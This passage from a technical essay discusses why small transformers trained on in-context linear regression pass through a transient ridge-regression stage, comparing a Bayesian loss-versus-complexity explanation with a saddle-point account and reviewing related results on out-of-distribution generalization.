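Transient ridge meets all the conditions for a transient capability. New tasks are an obvious test to choose in advance, and squared error has no threshold. After 15 examples, the ideal ridge predictor has an error of about 0.3 on a new task, compared with 8.1 for always predicting zero. For M = 128, the nearest known task typically lies at a squared distance of roughly 4 from a new one, so the specialized predictor's error is more than ten times that of ridge. Specialization replaces the ridge estimate itself, whereas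 the noise modes in the linear examples leave the useful mode intact.

### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Carroll and colleagues explain transient ridge with a result from Bayesian statistics. Suppose that instead of training by gradient descent, one started with a spread of possible weights and updated their probabilities after seeing n examples. For large n, the probability near a solution depends mainly on

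n·(loss) + λ·ln n,

and solutions with lower values are more probable. The number λ, the local learning coefficient, measures complexity. It resembles a count of parameters that discounts directions in which the weights can change without much effect on the loss.

The first term grows faster than the second, so a simple solution can be favored at small n but not at large n. It is favored as long as ln(n)/n exceeds the difference in loss divided by the difference in complexity. If the accurate solution's loss is 0.01 lower and its complexity is 20 higher, the switch happens at n ≈ 20,000. Halving the loss difference delays the switch to n ≈ 43,000.

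When M is small, the specialized solution is simpler and more accurate than ridge, so the network should approach it directly. At intermediate M, the specialized solution is more accurate but more complex, so the network should learn ridge first. At large M, the gain in accuracy is so small that the network would not switch from ridge before training ends.

To check this, Carroll and colleagues estimated λ for the trained networks by letting the weights move randomly near their final values and measuring how much the average loss rose. As M grew, the estimated complexity of the specialized solution increased, passing that of ridge at about the point where transient ridge appeared, and the loss difference between the two predictors shrank. Both trends are consistent with the explanation.

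These measurements also have limits. The complexity of the specialized solution stopped growing above M = 32, which surprised Carroll and colleagues and may mean that the networks only partly implement the predictor. The complexity figure for ridge comes from networks that ended training at ridge, and networks that only passed through it may have had different weights. For some values of M, λ spiked during training near the step of lowest error on new tasks, as expected if the networks were moving to a more complex solution. The spike was weaker or missing for larger intermediate M, possibly because a general decline in λ late in training hid it.

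### Growth rates or complexity

In the saddle account, growth rates near each saddle determine the order of solutions. The complexity account compares the solutions themselves and has no equation for how the weights move from one to another. Carroll and colleagues say the principle governing actual training is still unknown, and they use the formula only as a guide to its behaviour.

| Change or measurement | Saddle account | Loss and complexity | What Carroll and colleagues found |
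|---|---|---|---|
| More training tasks | Longer at ridge, because the pull towards specialization weakens | Longer at ridge, because specialization gains less | Lowest error on new tasks came later |
| Smaller starting weights | Longer at ridge | No effect in the leading terms | Not varied |
| Loss surface at ridge | Some direction leads down | Ridge is a local minimum | Not measured |
| Very long training | Network leaves ridge | Network leaves ridge | Networks with 362 or more tasks stayed |

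The trend with M therefore does not distinguish between the two explanations. Neither easily explains why the transformers fail to leave the ridge solution at large M, though under both they could stay there for more than 150,000 steps. Carroll and colleagues also suggest that limited capacity or a loss of flexibility late in training could be the cause.

The step counts are hard to compare with the laws for dwell times. The networks were trained with Adam, using a learning rate that rose in proportion to the step number over the first 50,000 steps. Going from M = 16 to M = 128 delays the lowest error by a factor of 5.7 in steps, but by a factor of 33 when steps are weighted by learning rate. The time of lowest error is also a turning point, not a dwell time.

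Carroll and colleagues did not test whether the ridge stage lies near a saddle, and the other experiments described here do not settle it. There is also reason to doubt that it does. Before the first example, ridge regression predicts zero, but a network that has learned its M tasks does best by predicting with their average. For M = 64, the squared length of that average is about 8/64 = 0.125, and moving the first prediction slightly toward the one this average gives lowers the loss immediately. If changing a single weight can do this, the gradient at the ridge solution is not zero. Ridge would then be neither a saddle nor a local minimum, and the network would slow down there because the slope is gentle. If the change needs two weights that are both near zero, a saddle remains possible.

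To distinguish these cases, one could train at M = 64 with plain gradient descent and a constant learning rate, from several scales of starting weights, and apply the tests for a saddle visit around the step with the lowest error on new tasks. If the network stayed near that point longer when the starting weights were smaller, the result would favour the saddle account; otherwise it would favour a gentle slope or the complexity account.

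### An early specialized solution

A specialized solution can also be the one that disappears as the range of training tasks widens. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained ten-layer transformers on similar regression sequences, with 50 examples and 10-dimensional inputs. Each task was a vector of length 1 within a fixed angle of a central direction v. When that angle was less than about 120°, the networks ended with a solution that worked only within the training range. When it was larger, they ended with one that worked for every direction. This is a difference between finished networks, not a change during a run.

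For narrow ranges, however, Goddard and colleagues also found two stages within training. In the first epoch, a network trained on tasks up to 45° from v learned to use only the part of each input along v. Later it also learned to use the other directions. Its training loss at first followed that of a second network whose inputs had everything perpendicular to v removed. This evidence is indirect because it compares the networks' losses, not their outputs.

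The order fits the growth-rate account well. Averaged over the tasks, the correlation between inputs and outputs, E[yx], equals the average task, which points along v. Rawal and DeWeese found that a fully connected network with one output leaves the origin along E[yx]. For tasks up to 45° from v in 10 dimensions, the average task is about 0.76 times v, and always predicting 0.76·(v·x) gives nearly 60% less squared error than predicting zero. This prediction needs no information from the earlier examples. The other directions average out over the tasks, so learning them helps only a network that infers the current task from those examples.

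Goddard and colleagues did not vary the starting scale or examine the gradient, so their result does not establish a saddle. They also report no test on which the early solution beats the later one. The later network still uses the direction v and adds the others, so the change looks more like a linear network adding a mode than like the loss of the ridge regression solution.
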